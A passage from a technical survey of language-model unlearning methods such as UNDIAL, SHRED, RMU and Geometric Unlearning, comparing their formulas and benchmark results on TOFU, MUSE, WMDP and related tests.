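Dong, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *UNDIAL*, subtract a constant $\gamma$ from the logit of the memorised token at every position in the forget set:

$$\tilde{z}_v = z_v - \gamma\,\mathbf{1}\{v = x_t\}$$

Here $z_v$ is the original model's logit for token $v$, and $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ in the forget text. The new model learns to match the probabilities computed from the edited logits.

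Suppose the original model gives "Historical" a probability of 0.90 after "writes in the genre of", and "Romance" 0.05. Subtracting 3 from the logit for "Historical" divides its odds by about 20. Its probability falls to 0.31 and that of "Romance" rises to 0.35, so greedy decoding picks the wrong genre. But if "Historical" had started at 0.999, the same subtraction would leave it at 0.98. To change the greedy choice, the subtracted constant has to be larger than the gap between the two highest logits, which is widest for the most strongly memorised text.

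Dong and colleagues tested UNDIAL on passages that a GPT-Neo model with 125 million weights had memorised in pretraining. They measured how much the model's continuations overlapped with the passages, and used MAUVE to measure the quality of its writing on other topics. MAUVE compares generated text with human text and has a maximum score of 1.

| Method | Overlap with memorised text | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|
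| Original model | 0.202 | 0.718 |
| NPO, weaker setting | 0.114 | 0.685 |
| UNDIAL, $\gamma = 3$ | 0.111 | 0.674 |
| NPO, stronger setting | 0.038 | 0.026 |
| UNDIAL, $\gamma = 10$ | 0.019 | 0.450 |

The two methods were equally good at mild unlearning. NPO's writing then collapsed when it removed more, while UNDIAL's got worse but stayed usable.

On the MUSE news articles, UNDIAL used no retain set but still scored above 0.4 on questions about the articles to be kept throughout a series of removals. The older methods' scores fell close to zero, even for those that used a retain set. The scores aren't fully comparable, because Dong and colleagues took the older ones from the benchmark's own paper and trained UNDIAL with small LoRA adapters.

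UNDIAL applies its unlearning loss to every word in the forget set, including the "of" after "genre". Dong and colleagues also tried applying the loss only to nouns and names, which a standard language parser can pick out. This preserved writing quality better for the same amount of forgetting, but they acknowledge that private information isn't always a noun or a name.

### How SHRED chooses what to forget

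*SHRED*, published in May 2026, replaces the parser with the model's own probabilities. In a memorised text, the words that carry specific information tend to be the ones the model finds hardest to predict, even if it predicts all of them well. "Historical" might have a probability of 0.90 and "of" one of 0.999. SHRED has four stages:

1. The frozen copy of the original model reads the forget set and assigns a probability to each token. SHRED ignores the question, or the first words of a document, because tokens there are unpredictable only for lack of context.
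2. SHRED ranks the remaining positions by the probability of the actual token and selects the lowest share $P$, usually 50%, for forgetting. The other positions serve as an implicit retain set.
3. At the selected positions, it removes the memorised token from the copy's prediction and rescales the rest to add up to one. At the other positions, the target is the copy's original prediction.
4. It trains the model to match these targets at all the positions.

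In the Montenegro example, the third stage works as follows. The UNDIAL target is included for comparison.

| Next token | Original model | UNDIAL target, $\gamma = 3$ | SHRED target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0 |
| Romance | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Fantasy | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| All others | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.20 |

With "Historical" gone, the probabilities of the other tokens add up to 0.10, so SHRED divides each probability by 0.10. "Romance" remains more likely than "Fantasy" by the same ratio as before. A second version also removes the most likely alternatives, which together make up 90% of the probability. This version is meant for cases where the model could state the same fact in other words.

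With $q_t$ as the target at position $t$ and $p_t$ as the new model's prediction, the loss is

$$L = \sum_t \text{KL}(q_t \,\|\, p_t), \qquad \text{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_v q_v \log\frac{q_v}{p_v}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal. If the other tokens keep their proportions, the loss at the "Historical" position is $-\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that "Historical" still has. The loss starts at 2.3 and drops to 0.01 once $p$ reaches 0.01, so reducing $p$ further barely lowers it.

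To save memory, SHRED compares the model's distribution with the target distribution only over the target's most likely tokens. Taken literally, the published formula rescales both distributions over these tokens, which do not include the memorised token. The original model would then match the target from the start and training would change nothing, so the code presumably includes the memorised token in the comparison.

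The fixed share is imprecise for short answers. At 50%, SHRED selects five of the ten words about Montenegro, although only two state the fact. It can also miss part of a fact, because a word that is hard to guess at first may be easy to predict from the words just before it. This may have happened in one of the published examples. Asked for the birth date of Rajeev Majumdar, an invented author born on June 9, 1951, the unlearned model answers March 25, 1951. *SHRED* counts this as forgotten, but the year is still right, whereas the retrained reference gave 1971.

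Sparing some positions seems to help overall. When the researchers varied $P$ on TOFU, values between 50% and 75% gave the best balance of forgetting and utility. Setting $P$ to 100%, which makes the method close to UNDIAL, was worse.

### SHRED compared with the retrained reference

Besides TOFU, MUSE and RWKU, the tests included Hubble, a set of eight-billion-parameter models trained from scratch. One of these models was pretrained without the forget set, so it can serve as a retrained reference for knowledge learned in pretraining. RWKU and WMDP have no such reference.

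| Test bed | Target: before | Reference | SHRED | Retained: before | Reference | SHRED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE, news | 0.584 | 0.208 | 0.202 | 0.552 | 0.550 | 0.389 |
| MUSE, books | 0.594 | 0.289 | 0.237 | 0.669 | 0.745 | 0.519 |
| RWKU | 80.1 | – | 27.7 | 63.5 | – | 56.5 |
| Hubble, facts about people and things | 1.000 | 0.119 | 0.113 | 0.501 | 0.515 | 0.512 |
| Hubble, literature | 0.197 | 0.169 | 0.176 | 0.501 | 0.515 | 0.505 |

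SHRED came close to the reference on the target wherever a reference exists. The Hubble result on facts is the most impressive, because the model had learned them in pretraining and could recite the passages perfectly. The literature result means little, because the original model reproduced barely more of those passages than the reference did.

The "retained" columns for RWKU and Hubble show results on tests of general ability. Only the MUSE scores measure knowledge similar to the target, and SHRED scored about 30% below the reference on both MUSE sets. Methods with a retain set did no better than SHRED on the books, where their highest score was 0.512.

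On TOFU, SHRED lowered the average probability of the target answers to 0.055. Its model utility was 0.66, above the reference's 0.61, but that average again doesn't show the damage to similar knowledge. The probability of correct answers about the other invented authors fell from 0.99 to 0.74. Gradient difference, which trained on those authors, kept it at 0.89.

Scores on real authors and world facts improved. For example, the SHRED model correctly named Khushwant Singh as the author of *Train to Pakistan*, which both the original model and the reference got wrong. *SHRED* attributes the improvement to recovering real knowledge that fine-tuning on invented authors had crowded out. If so, the method partly reversed the whole fine-tuning, including the part it should have kept. When the target comes from pretraining, the model has no earlier state with better knowledge to return to, so this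 gain probably wouldn't occur.

The relearning test includes the retrained reference as a baseline, which Deeb and Roger found missing from most such tests. The researchers trained the reference and several unlearned models on 40 of the 400 forget questions for 200 steps. The average probability of the target answers rose by 0.05 for the reference, 0.15 for SHRED, 0.47 for NPO and 0.67 for RMU. The reference's rise reflects new learning alone, so about two-thirds of SHRED's rise was probably recovered knowledge, still far less than NPO or RMU recovered. The RMU run must differ from the one in the main comparison, which left the probability at 0.82, too high to rise by 0.67.

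SHRED also did fairly well on membership tests, with a PrivLeak of −12.2 on the news articles, compared with −99.8 before unlearning. But it was −37.9 on the books and −38.6 on TOFU, so the tests could still somewhat detect that the model had been trained on those forget texts. The result on the news articles required updating on one or two examples at a time for about 10,000 steps. With 32 examples at a time and the same training time, PrivLeak hardly changed.

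Working so closely from the forget text also limits what SHRED can remove. On the cybersecurity part of WMDP, it lowered accuracy by only 3 to 5 points. Just 46% of the correct answers shared even one keyword with the documents in the forget set, and when the researchers read five of the matches, only one involved the same knowledge.

### Correcting the direction of each step

A different way to protect other knowledge is to change the direction in which unlearning moves the weights. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GRU*, check at each step whether the forgetting update would raise the loss on a retain set. If it would, they remove the part responsible. For gradient ascent, with $g_F$ and $g_R$ as the gradients of the ordinary loss on the forget and retain sets, the new direction is

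$$\tilde{g} = g_F - \frac{\max(g_F\cdot g_R,\,0)}{\|g_R\|^2}\,g_R$$

In the earlier example with three weights, the two gradients were $(2, 3, 0)$ and $(2, 0, 1)$. Their inner product is 4 and the squared length of $g_R$ is 5, so the method subtracts 0.8 times $g_R$, which leaves $(0.4, 3, -0.8)$. To a first approximation, a step in this direction doesn't change the retain loss. With a learning rate of 0.01, the step still raises the forget loss by 0.098, compared with 0.13 for the uncorrected step.

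On the 5% split of TOFU, this correction raised the logarithm of gradient ascent's forget quality from −16.93 to −3.52, where 0 is a perfect match with the reference. This is a large improvement, but the score is still below the usual threshold. GRU needs a retain set because the correction depends entirely on $g_R$, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of the retain data is critical to the method.

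Their version without retain data, TRU, uses the rest of the forget set as a substitute for retain data when it processes each forget example. It briefly fine-tunes the model on one forget example, or a small batch, and records the change in the weights. Subtracting this change should make the model forget the example. Before subtracting it, TRU removes the part that would harm the model's performance on the rest of the forget set. It then averages the corrected changes over all the examples.

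Protecting examples that the model is also supposed to forget makes sense if the examples mostly share grammar and ordinary phrases, while each contains a different fact. By the same logic, TRU might protect anything that all the examples share, such as the name of the person they are about. It would also have no set of examples to use if the request concerned a single short text.

On the 10% split with Llama-2-7B, TRU had a model utility of 0.47, compared with 0.29 for NPO without a retain set and 0.61 for the retrained reference. Log forget quality was −4.92 for TRU and −8.70 for NPO. TRU therefore did better than NPO on both measures, but its utility was almost a quarter lower than the reference's, and it still failed the forget-quality test.

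### Limiting the forget loss

Two other methods are designed to do less damage by making the forget loss less aggressive, without anchoring the model to its original predictions.

FLAT, which Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning via Loss Adjustment with Only Forget Data*, introduced, pairs each forget question with a substitute answer, such as "I don't know" or something irrelevant. One version of its loss is

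$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\tanh(P_f) - \tfrac{1}{2}\tanh(P_e)$$

where $P_f$ is the average probability of the tokens in the true answer and $P_e$ the same average for the substitute. Since both averages lie between 0 and 1, the loss can't fall below about −0.38. Unlike basic refusal tuning, it also directly lowers the probability of the later words in the true answer. Wang and colleagues report stronger unlearning than existing methods on TOFU, MUSE and the Harry Potter books, with less effect on other abilities.

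FLAT did less well in a later comparison, *CALIBURN* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), which tested it on the biology part of WMDP. One pass over the data barely changed accuracy on hazardous questions, from 63.7% to 63.6%. A second pass at the same learning rate lowered it to 25.6%, but MMLU accuracy also fell, from 58.1% to 27.2%, close to guessing. A bounded loss can evidently still ruin a model, because the bound applies only to the forget examples.

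CALIBURN itself, from February 2026, is gradient ascent with a weight on each token:

$$w = \beta\,\frac{p^{\beta}}{p^{\beta} + (1-p)^{\beta}}$$

Here $p$ is the token's current probability. With $\beta = 2$, the weight is 1.99 for a token at 0.95, 1 for a token at 0.5 and 0.02 for a token at 0.1, so CALIBURN almost stops lowering a token's probability once that probability is low. Unlike NPO's weight, this weight depends only on the token's current probability, so CALIBURN needs no copy of the original model.

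The weight doesn't distinguish facts from grammar, since a model is usually very confident about both in a text it has memorised. In a sample of words from a Harry Potter test, the probability of "Snape" fell by 90% and that of "Harry" by 26%. The probability of most ordinary words fell by less than 17%, but that of "a" fell by half.

### How much does a retain set still help?

Yang and colleagues ran several methods with and without a retain loss on the same task, removing knowledge of Harry Potter from a Llama model with three billion weights. This tests what a retain set contributes more directly than comparing different methods does. Before unlearning, the model scored 40.0 on questions about the books and 60.5 on MMLU. In the table, weighted gradient ascent and SatImp are two ways of weighting individual tokens.

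| Method | Harry Potter, no retain loss | MMLU, no retain loss | Harry Potter, with retain loss | MMLU, with retain loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 24.9 | 38.3 | 60.2 |
| NPO | 25.2 | 54.8 | 33.6 | 59.5 |
| Weighted gradient ascent | 2.1 | 50.4 | 13.3 | 59.5 |
| SatImp | 0.0 | 41.8 | 0.0 | 41.8 |
| CALIBURN | 2.3 | 52.2 | 0.0 | 59.5 |

Without retain data, CALIBURN removed nearly all the target knowledge but lost 8 points on MMLU. With retain data, it lost only 1 point and removed slightly more of the target knowledge. For three of the other methods, the retain loss protected MMLU scores but weakened forgetting, and for SatImp it made no difference.

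The forget set also affects how well other knowledge is preserved. When Yang and colleagues replaced the novels with 132 short questions and answers about them, CALIBURN reached a Harry Potter score of 0.7 and an MMLU score of 59.1, apparently without a retain loss. The short answers probably helped, as they did with CONFS. For a target of this kind, a better forget set may preserve much of the knowledge that a retain set would.

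Retain data mattered more on WMDP biology. RMU's MMLU score was 57.2 with its usual retain data and 25.5 without it. CALIBURN scored 51.4 without retain data, with about as much forgetting.

### What happens to knowledge outside the forget set?

UNDIAL and SHRED preserve the model's behaviour only on the text they process. If Montenegro had a colleague whom none of the twenty question-answer pairs mention, neither loss would refer to the colleague. Anchoring common phrases gives some indirect protection, because facts about the colleague rely on the same grammar. But by the inner-product rule, anchoring can't protect knowledge whose gradients have little in common with those of the anchored words.

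SHRED could do more damage to knowledge about a neighbour who does appear in the forget set. If a passage about Montenegro also gave the colleague's birthplace, the name of the town would probably be among the least predictable words. SHRED would then select that name for forgetting, because it treats low-probability words as informative regardless of whom the information is about.

Hou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Memories, Muting Neurons*, extend the anchor beyond the exact forget text. Their method, NeuMuter, makes altered copies of each forget example by replacing random words using BERT, an older language model that fills in blanks. It then weakens neurons chosen to disrupt the model's recall of the original text without changing its predictions on the altered copies. It changes only about 1% of the neurons in one type of layer. On small GPT-Neo models, accuracy on standard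 classification tasks fell by less than half a percentage point. However, the altered copies resemble the forget text in wording and needn't contain true facts about anyone. The neighbour questions that Li and colleagues generate in MAGE and the synthetic prompts about other names in Geometric Unlearning come closer to safeguarding neighbours, but both amount to a substitute retain set.

Some of the studies did measure knowledge outside the forget set. UNDIAL and SHRED both reported scores on the MUSE texts to be kept, and SHRED gave separate figures for the other authors in TOFU. TRU's utility score includes those authors, but only as part of an average. CALIBURN's tests without retain data mainly used MMLU, and on TOFU it trained with a retain loss. Even with that loss, utility on the 5% split fell from 0.52 to 0.42. Without the invented authors, the score fell only from 0.46 to 0.44, so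 the damage was again greatest for the knowledge most similar to the target.

These tests cover texts that are of the same kind as the target and that the models learned in the same round of fine-tuning. The other authors in TOFU have no particular connection to Montenegro, so their scores are little evidence of whether a model would keep what it knows about a colleague or relative of Montenegro.

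General tests can also miss damage that appears only when a prompt touches on the forgotten subject. Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RA²*, put a WMDP question in front of ordinary MMLU questions and scored only the MMLU answers. The accuracy of a model unlearned with RMU dropped from 56.4% to 29.4%. The model answered correctly when asked which pigment makes plants green, but after an introduction that mentioned biosecurity it produced "This is a saaaa". Some of the drop in accuracy may occur because the extra question is distracting, but a model unlearned with their own method, which uses a retain set, fell only from 56.6% to 43.0%. The UNDIAL, SHRED and CALIBURN papers do not include this test.

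The RWKU benchmark comes closest to measuring how unlearning a real person affects closely related knowledge. SHRED tests its method on RWKU and describes the benchmark's neighbour questions, which cover this related knowledge, in an appendix, but it reports scores only for the target and for general ability.

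## Does changing the model's hidden states resolve the tension?

Most of the methods discussed so far train a model on its output, meaning the probabilities it assigns to the words in an answer, a refusal or a retained passage. Geometric Unlearning (GU) belongs to a smaller group that sets targets for the model's hidden states. Tan and colleagues argue that this allows strong unlearning using only a name, with little damage to other knowledge.

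A language model represents each token as a vector of a few thousand numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-2-7B). Each layer adds to the vector, partly using the vectors of earlier tokens, and the result is the token's hidden state at that layer. After the last layer, the model rescales the hidden state and multiplies it by a matrix to get a logit for every token in the vocabulary. In a question about Carmen Montenegro, the hidden states from the name onwards can carry information about the novelist, and the state at the end of the question determines the first token of the reply.

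### RMU

RMU, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, pushes the hidden states off course whenever the model reads text on the forbidden subject. Li and colleagues introduced it with the WMDP benchmark of hazardous knowledge. Averaged over tokens, its loss is

$$L = \|h(x_f) - c\,u\|^2 + \alpha\,\|h(x_r) - h_0(x_r)\|^2$$

Here $h(x_f)$ is the hidden state at one chosen layer for a token of forget text, $u$ is a random direction that stays fixed during training, and $c$ is a constant that sets how far training pushes the hidden state. The second term keeps the hidden states on retain text close to those of the original model, $h_0(x_r)$. Training changes only the chosen layer and the two before it. On forget text, the later layers receive unusually long vectors that point in a meaningless direction, and they can't process these vectors properly.

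On the Zephyr-7B model, accuracy on hazardous biology fell from 63.7% to 31.2%, close to chance, while accuracy on the general MMLU exam fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. The small drop in the overall MMLU score doesn't reflect the larger losses in subjects close to the hazardous material. The model kept its knowledge of college biology and computer science but lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology and computer security.

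Computing the loss on hidden states didn't remove the conflict between strong unlearning and preserving knowledge of neighbouring subjects. Li and colleagues had collected retain texts on biology and computer security that could have protected these subjects, but RMU worked better without them, because training on text so close to the target taught the model the hazardous material again. Li and colleagues used general Wikipedia text instead, which doesn't show where the hazardous subject ends.

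Li and colleagues also tested whether the knowledge remained in the model after unlearning. Linear probes on the hidden states did only slightly better than chance. They also ran an automatic search for adversarial prompts on one biology and one cybersecurity question. Before unlearning, the search got answers from a 34-billion-weight model in fewer than 50 steps, but after unlearning it still got only gibberish after 2,500 steps. Even so, they wrote that because RMU changes just three layers, it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". The high recovery rates that Deeb and Roger later measured support that suspicion.

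### From scrambling to refusing

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *LUNAR*, replaced RMU's random direction with one that leads to a refusal. They average the hidden states for prompts that the model already declines to answer, such as harmful requests or questions about imaginary countries. They then subtract the average for the forget set:

$$r = \text{mean}(h_{\text{reference}}) - \text{mean}(h_{\text{forget}})$$

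Training adjusts one matrix in a middle layer so that each forget state moves by $r$ while the retain states stay where they were. When asked for the date of a forgotten contract, the trained model replies that it can't determine the date and names the two companies. Shen and colleagues call this "controllability" and prefer it to invented answers or gibberish. They also claim that a retrained model behaves this way, but in their own example the retrained model makes up a date.

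LUNAR needs both a forget set and a retain set. Like LUNAR, GU is designed to move hidden states towards a refusal, but it uses generated prompts.

### How Geometric Unlearning works

Tan and colleagues start from research showing that the hidden state at the end of a prompt already predicts features of the reply, such as its length or the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. If so, changing that state should redirect the whole reply, and a few prompts might be enough to do it.

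GU first characterizes refusals by the hidden states that accompany them. Tan and colleagues collect safe reference prompts, which reliably produce refusals or expressions of uncertainty, and record the hidden state at the end of each. They compute the mean $\mu$ of these states and use principal component analysis to find the four directions in which the states vary most. These directions form the columns of $V$, and $P = VV^\top$ projects any vector onto the four-dimensional "safe" subspace.

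Next, the language model GPT-5 writes 20 to 30 prompts around the anchor, the target's name. The prompts cover eight kinds of request, including a short biography, a comparison, a dialogue and a paraphrase. One example is "In a fictional setting, write a two-sentence bio for Nikolai Abilov." For each appearance of the name, GU averages the hidden states in a small window of tokens around it to get a vector $z$, and subtracts the safe mean:

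$$\tilde z = z - \mu, \qquad \tilde z_{\text{in}} = P\tilde z, \qquad \tilde z_{\text{out}} = \tilde z - P\tilde z$$

Two losses act on this difference. The first pulls the state towards the safe mean:

$$L_{\text{cent}} = \|\tilde z\|^2$$

The second penalises whatever lies outside the safe subspace. It reflects the vector by reversing the outside part, then measures the angle between the vector and its reflection:

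$$L_{\text{fold}} = 1 - \cos(\tilde z_{\text{in}} + \tilde z_{\text{out}},\; \tilde z_{\text{in}} - \tilde z_{\text{out}}) = 2\,\frac{\|\tilde z_{\text{out}}\|^2}{\|\tilde z\|^2}$$

Suppose $\tilde z$ has a component of 3 inside the subspace and 4 outside it. The first loss, which pulls the state to the mean, is the squared length, $9 + 16 = 25$. The second loss is $2 \times 16/25 = 1.28$. Halving both components reduces the first loss to 6.25 but leaves the second at 1.28, because the second depends only on direction. Removing only the outside component from the original $\tilde z$ reduces the second loss to zero, even though the state is still 3 away from the mean.

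To protect other behaviour, GU uses a frozen copy of the original model as a teacher. The new model has to match the teacher's predictions in two places:

$$L_{\text{retain}} = \underbrace{\text{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, p_\theta)}_{\text{target prompts, outside the window}} + \underbrace{\text{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, p_\theta)}_{\text{prompts about other names}}$$

where $p_0$ is the teacher's prediction and $p_\theta$ the new model's. GPT-5 writes the prompts about other names too. Half of them use names that resemble the target's, by sharing a first name or surname, for example. The other half use unrelated names. All the people are fictional, so the prompts teach the model to treat "Carmen Vega" differently from "Carmen Montenegro", but they contain no facts about Montenegro's real neighbours.

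The training data are modest but no smaller than TOFU's forget set, which has 400 question-answer pairs in the 10% split. That split covers 20 authors, and 20 to 30 prompts for each make 400 to 600 prompts, plus an equal number of retain prompts. On Llama-2-7B, the whole process took 46 minutes, including 12 minutes to generate the prompts.

### Results on TOFU

The table compares GU with RMU and UNDIAL on the 10% split. UNDIAL trains a model to match edited versions of the original model's predictions. GU was the only one of the three without access to the true question-answer pairs.

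| Model | Method | Extraction strength | ROUGE on target | PrivLeak | Model utility | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | RMU | 0.062 | 0.358 | −68.1 | 0.448 | −0.150 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | UNDIAL | 0.046 | 0.295 | −96.4 | 0.560 | −0.038 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GU | 0.172 | 0.060 | −22.3 | 0.577 | −0.021 |
| Llama-2-7B | RMU | 0.027 | 0.097 | 57.4 | 0.030 | −0.593 |
| Llama-2-7B | UNDIAL | 0.032 | 0.276 | −95.0 | 0.518 | −0.105 |
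| Llama-2-7B | GU | 0.114 | 0.058 | −1.5 | 0.598 | −0.025 |

GU kept more utility than either of the other two on both models, and its replies shared almost no words with the true answers. But on the 1B model, its extraction strength was the worst of the seven methods Tan and colleagues tested. On the 7B model, gradient difference with the real data beat GU on extraction strength, ROUGE and utility but had a far worse PrivLeak.

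Exact memorization on the 1B model fell from 0.974 to 0.524. The 0.524 may not reflect much remaining knowledge, because in *TULIP*, a larger Llama model that had never seen the forget set predicted 61% of the answer tokens correctly on the 5% split. GU's score was also the third lowest of the seven methods. Its extraction strength is harder to discount as a sign of remaining knowledge, since the other six methods all scored below 0.1.

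GU's advantages look less stable on the other splits. On the 5% split, the 1B model lost 0.087 of utility with GU and only 0.029 with UNDIAL. GU's PrivLeak on the 7B model was −1.5 on the 10% split, 28.3 on the 5% split and −40.3 on the 1% split, so the near-perfect value on the 10% split may be partly due to chance. GU's forget quality on the 1B model fell from 0.579 on the 1% split to 0.052 on the 5% split and to less than 0.000001 on the 10% split. *K-Bench* (2026) warns that a model can score high on forget quality by refusing, even if the information is still recoverable, but GU's score on the largest split was low anyway.

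RMU's settings probably explain why the 7B model lost nearly all its utility. In *TULIP*'s experiments on the 5% split with an 8B Llama model, RMU had a utility of 0.942, compared with 0.943 for the retrained reference. *TULIP* calculates utility differently, as an average of ROUGE scores, but a model that had lost nearly all its utility would not score this close to the reference on that measure either.

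On UnlearnPII, a second benchmark about personal details, GU generally kept utility high. Methods that suppressed the details more strongly, such as RMU and gradient ascent, also reduced utility more.

### Which parts of the method matter?

Tan and colleagues removed one component at a time on Llama-2-7B and the 5% split:

| Version | Extraction strength | ROUGE on target | Model utility |
|---|---|---|---|
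| Full method | 0.069 | 0.051 | 0.591 |
| Without the pull to the mean | 0.192 | 0.277 | 0.597 |
| Without the penalty outside the subspace | 0.372 | 0.391 | 0.603 |
| Without the frozen teacher | 0.008 | 0.045 | 0.201 |

The last row still shows the conflict between unlearning strength and preservation of other knowledge. Without retain data, GU forgets much more thoroughly but ruins the model. The method therefore still needs a retain set, which it generates itself.

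It is surprising that the subspace penalty is important, because a state that reaches the safe mean has nothing left outside the subspace. Tan and colleagues explain that training stops before the states reach the mean, so the direction of what remains matters. Their implementation also directly penalises the size of the part outside the subspace, whereas the term in their formula can never exceed 2. This could make the penalty stronger than the formula implies.

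The evidence that refusals occupy a small subspace is moderately good. On the two edited layers of Llama-2-7B, four directions account for 63% and 58% of the variation among the safe states, and 16 directions account for 98%. But the 98% may only reflect a small number of prompts. Tan and colleagues tried at most 20 prompts in a separate test, and the states from 20 prompts span at most 19 dimensions after subtracting the mean. If they used about that many here, 16 directions would cover most of the variation whatever the states looked like. Four directions would cover only a little over a fifth if the states had no structure, so the 63% and 58% do indicate some.

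Using more safe prompts helps up to a point. Utility on the 1B model was 0.335 with two prompts, 0.508 with ten and 0.515 with twenty. Two prompts are too few for a four-dimensional subspace because they define only one direction of variation.

### Do the synthetic prompts contain the facts?

GU's competitors in the main comparison had better data, so Tan and colleagues also gave every method the same synthetic prompts. These are the results on the 1B model:

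| Method | Extraction strength | ROUGE on target | Model utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.112 | 0.319 | 0.231 |
| Gradient difference | 0.513 | 0.615 | 0.561 |
| NPO | 0.627 | 0.751 | 0.594 |
| SimNPO | 0.648 | 0.768 | 0.594 |
| UNDIAL | 0.701 | 0.818 | 0.600 |
| RMU | 0.696 | 0.797 | 0.592 |
| GU | 0.172 | 0.060 | 0.577 |

They conclude that GU's success comes from its geometric objective, since the same data did little for the other methods. But the prompts contain none of the facts that the other methods are supposed to remove. The instructions to GPT-5 forbid real claims about the named person and ask for a generic placeholder as the answer to every question, which is always "Not sure" in the published examples.

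Gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO, SimNPO and UNDIAL all make the given answer less likely. With these data, they would train the model to stop saying "Not sure." The loss doesn't involve historical fiction or any other fact about the target, so these methods had almost no chance of removing such facts. Gradient ascent lowered extraction strength only by damaging the model as a whole. A fairer test would apply these methods to questions and answers drawn from the model itself, as MAGE and CONFS do, and would still require only the target's name.

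RMU's failure is more informative because RMU doesn't need answers. It disrupts the hidden states on whatever text it receives, and the synthetic prompts contain the name. RMU reached an extraction strength of 0.062 with the true pairs, but the disruption learned from the synthetic prompts apparently didn't carry over to TOFU's questions.

Unlike RMU, LUNAR also suppressed facts when trained on the synthetic data. In a separate comparison on the 7B model, it reached an extraction strength of 0.174 with that data, not far from GU's 0.114, but its utility was only 0.312, compared with GU's 0.598. With the original data, LUNAR scored 0.127 and 0.513. The two methods that aim for a refusal could therefore suppress facts using prompts that don't contain them, while RMU, which aims for a random direction, could not. This suggests that a name is sufficient because these methods aim for a refusal,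 and that GU's particular geometry and its teacher help mainly with preserving other knowledge.

Comparing GU with ordinary refusal tuning would show directly how much GU gains by acting on hidden states. Refusal tuning needs only questions about the target, each followed by "Not sure." Tan and colleagues chose their baselines from Dorna and colleagues' OpenUnlearning software, which includes two versions of refusal tuning, but they included neither in their comparison, so the size of that gain is unknown.

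### Is it more than refusal tuning?

Tan and colleagues class GU's replies as refusals or expressions of uncertainty. Gradient ascent mostly produces blanks, and the other five methods substitute unrelated content. Tan and colleagues consider GU's replies safer because they neither mislead the user nor turn into gibberish. Others have made the same argument for refusal tuning, and the same doubt applies here, since a model that outputs an expression of uncertainty may still contain the answer.

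GU seems to affect more of the answer than the basic refusal loss, which can leave everything after the first token untouched. GU's extraction strength of 0.172 means a tester had to supply 83% of a typical answer before the model completed the rest exactly. One possible reason is that answers in TOFU often repeat the author's name, so the trained response to the name can interrupt the answer as well as the question. This lowers extraction strength even if the model still knows the fact that follows.

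The choice of layers points towards a change in what the model says. Tan and colleagues applied GU to different layers of the 1B model:

| Layers aligned | Extraction strength | Model utility | Passes over the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.498 | 0.588 | 40 |
| First five | 0.502 | 0.591 | 40 |
| Middle | 0.487 | 0.591 | 40 |
| Last | 0.182 | 0.579 | 22 |
| Last two | 0.172 | 0.577 | 27 |
| Last five | 0.165 | 0.568 | 35 |

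Only late layers gave good results, which they attribute to these layers' direct influence on the output. At the last layer, the method comes close to output training, because only a rescaling and one matrix separate that layer's hidden state from the next-token probabilities. A state near the safe mean therefore gives roughly the probabilities found at the start of a refusal, so pulling states towards that mean is much like training the model to start a refusal near the name.

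*TULIP* provides evidence that facts form earlier. It took one hidden state from a model trained on the forgotten authors and inserted it at the same layer of a reference model retrained without them. The reference's accuracy on the next answer token rose from 61% to 100%. Since the reference's remaining layers had never learned the fact, the inserted state must already have contained the answer, and those layers only had to turn it into a word. The earliest layer at which this worked varied widely between tokens.

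If GU changes the weights of only the last two layers, many facts will form before its edits take effect. Shone and Dunlap found this pattern in several other unlearned models. If the gradient also changes earlier weights, GU could alter the layers where a fact forms, but its losses still reward only a late state that resembles a refusal.

Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, show mathematically why clean output proves so little about hidden states. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give the same prediction as 5, 4 and 3. If a fact is stored along a direction that raises all logits equally, it is invisible in the output but fully present in the hidden state. More generally, suppose that moving one unit along the direction changes the logits by at most $\varepsilon$, apart from a shift common to all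 of them. Then

$$I(S; Z \mid C) \le \varepsilon^2\,\text{Var}(\mu_S)$$

where $S$ is the fact, $Z$ the next token, $C$ the text so far and $\mu_S$ the average position along the direction for a given fact. As $\varepsilon$ approaches zero, the output reveals nothing, while the information in the hidden state doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$ at all. The theorem shows that hiding is possible, not that any method does it.

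To find out, they trained a small decoder on the hidden states at each layer, using 80% of the forget questions, and tested it on the rest. Unlike the linear probes in the original RMU tests, the decoder writes out full answers. Asked about the year of a stag party in the MUSE news set, a model unlearned with NPO answered 2004, but the decoder at a late layer gave the correct year, 2005. For almost all the methods they tested on TOFU, including RMU, the models' hidden states revealed more than their output. The decoder was trained on other questions about the same authors, so it may have guessed some answers rather than recovered them. They didn't test GU, but its losses don't include such a decoder, and they recommend training against one.

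### What hidden-state methods can do with the facts

*TULIP* chooses a layer for each token based on its finding about where answers form. It multiplies each intermediate state by the model's output matrix to see which token that state would predict, then picks the earliest layer from which the true token remains the top prediction. Training then makes the state at that layer perpendicular to the true token's output vector, so that the state no longer predicts that token.

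In one experiment, the researchers kept the losses of older methods but applied them at the layers chosen this way. They used the 5% split and an eight-billion-weight Llama model:

| Loss | Utility: usual place | Utility: chosen layers | Forget quality: usual place | Forget quality: chosen layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 0.942 | 0.937 | 0.088 | 0.394 |
| SimNPO | 0.875 | 0.940 | 0.003 | 0.112 |
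| NPO | 0.859 | 0.945 | 0.394 | 0.545 |
| Gradient difference | 0.797 | 0.944 | 0.000000004 | 0.0001 |

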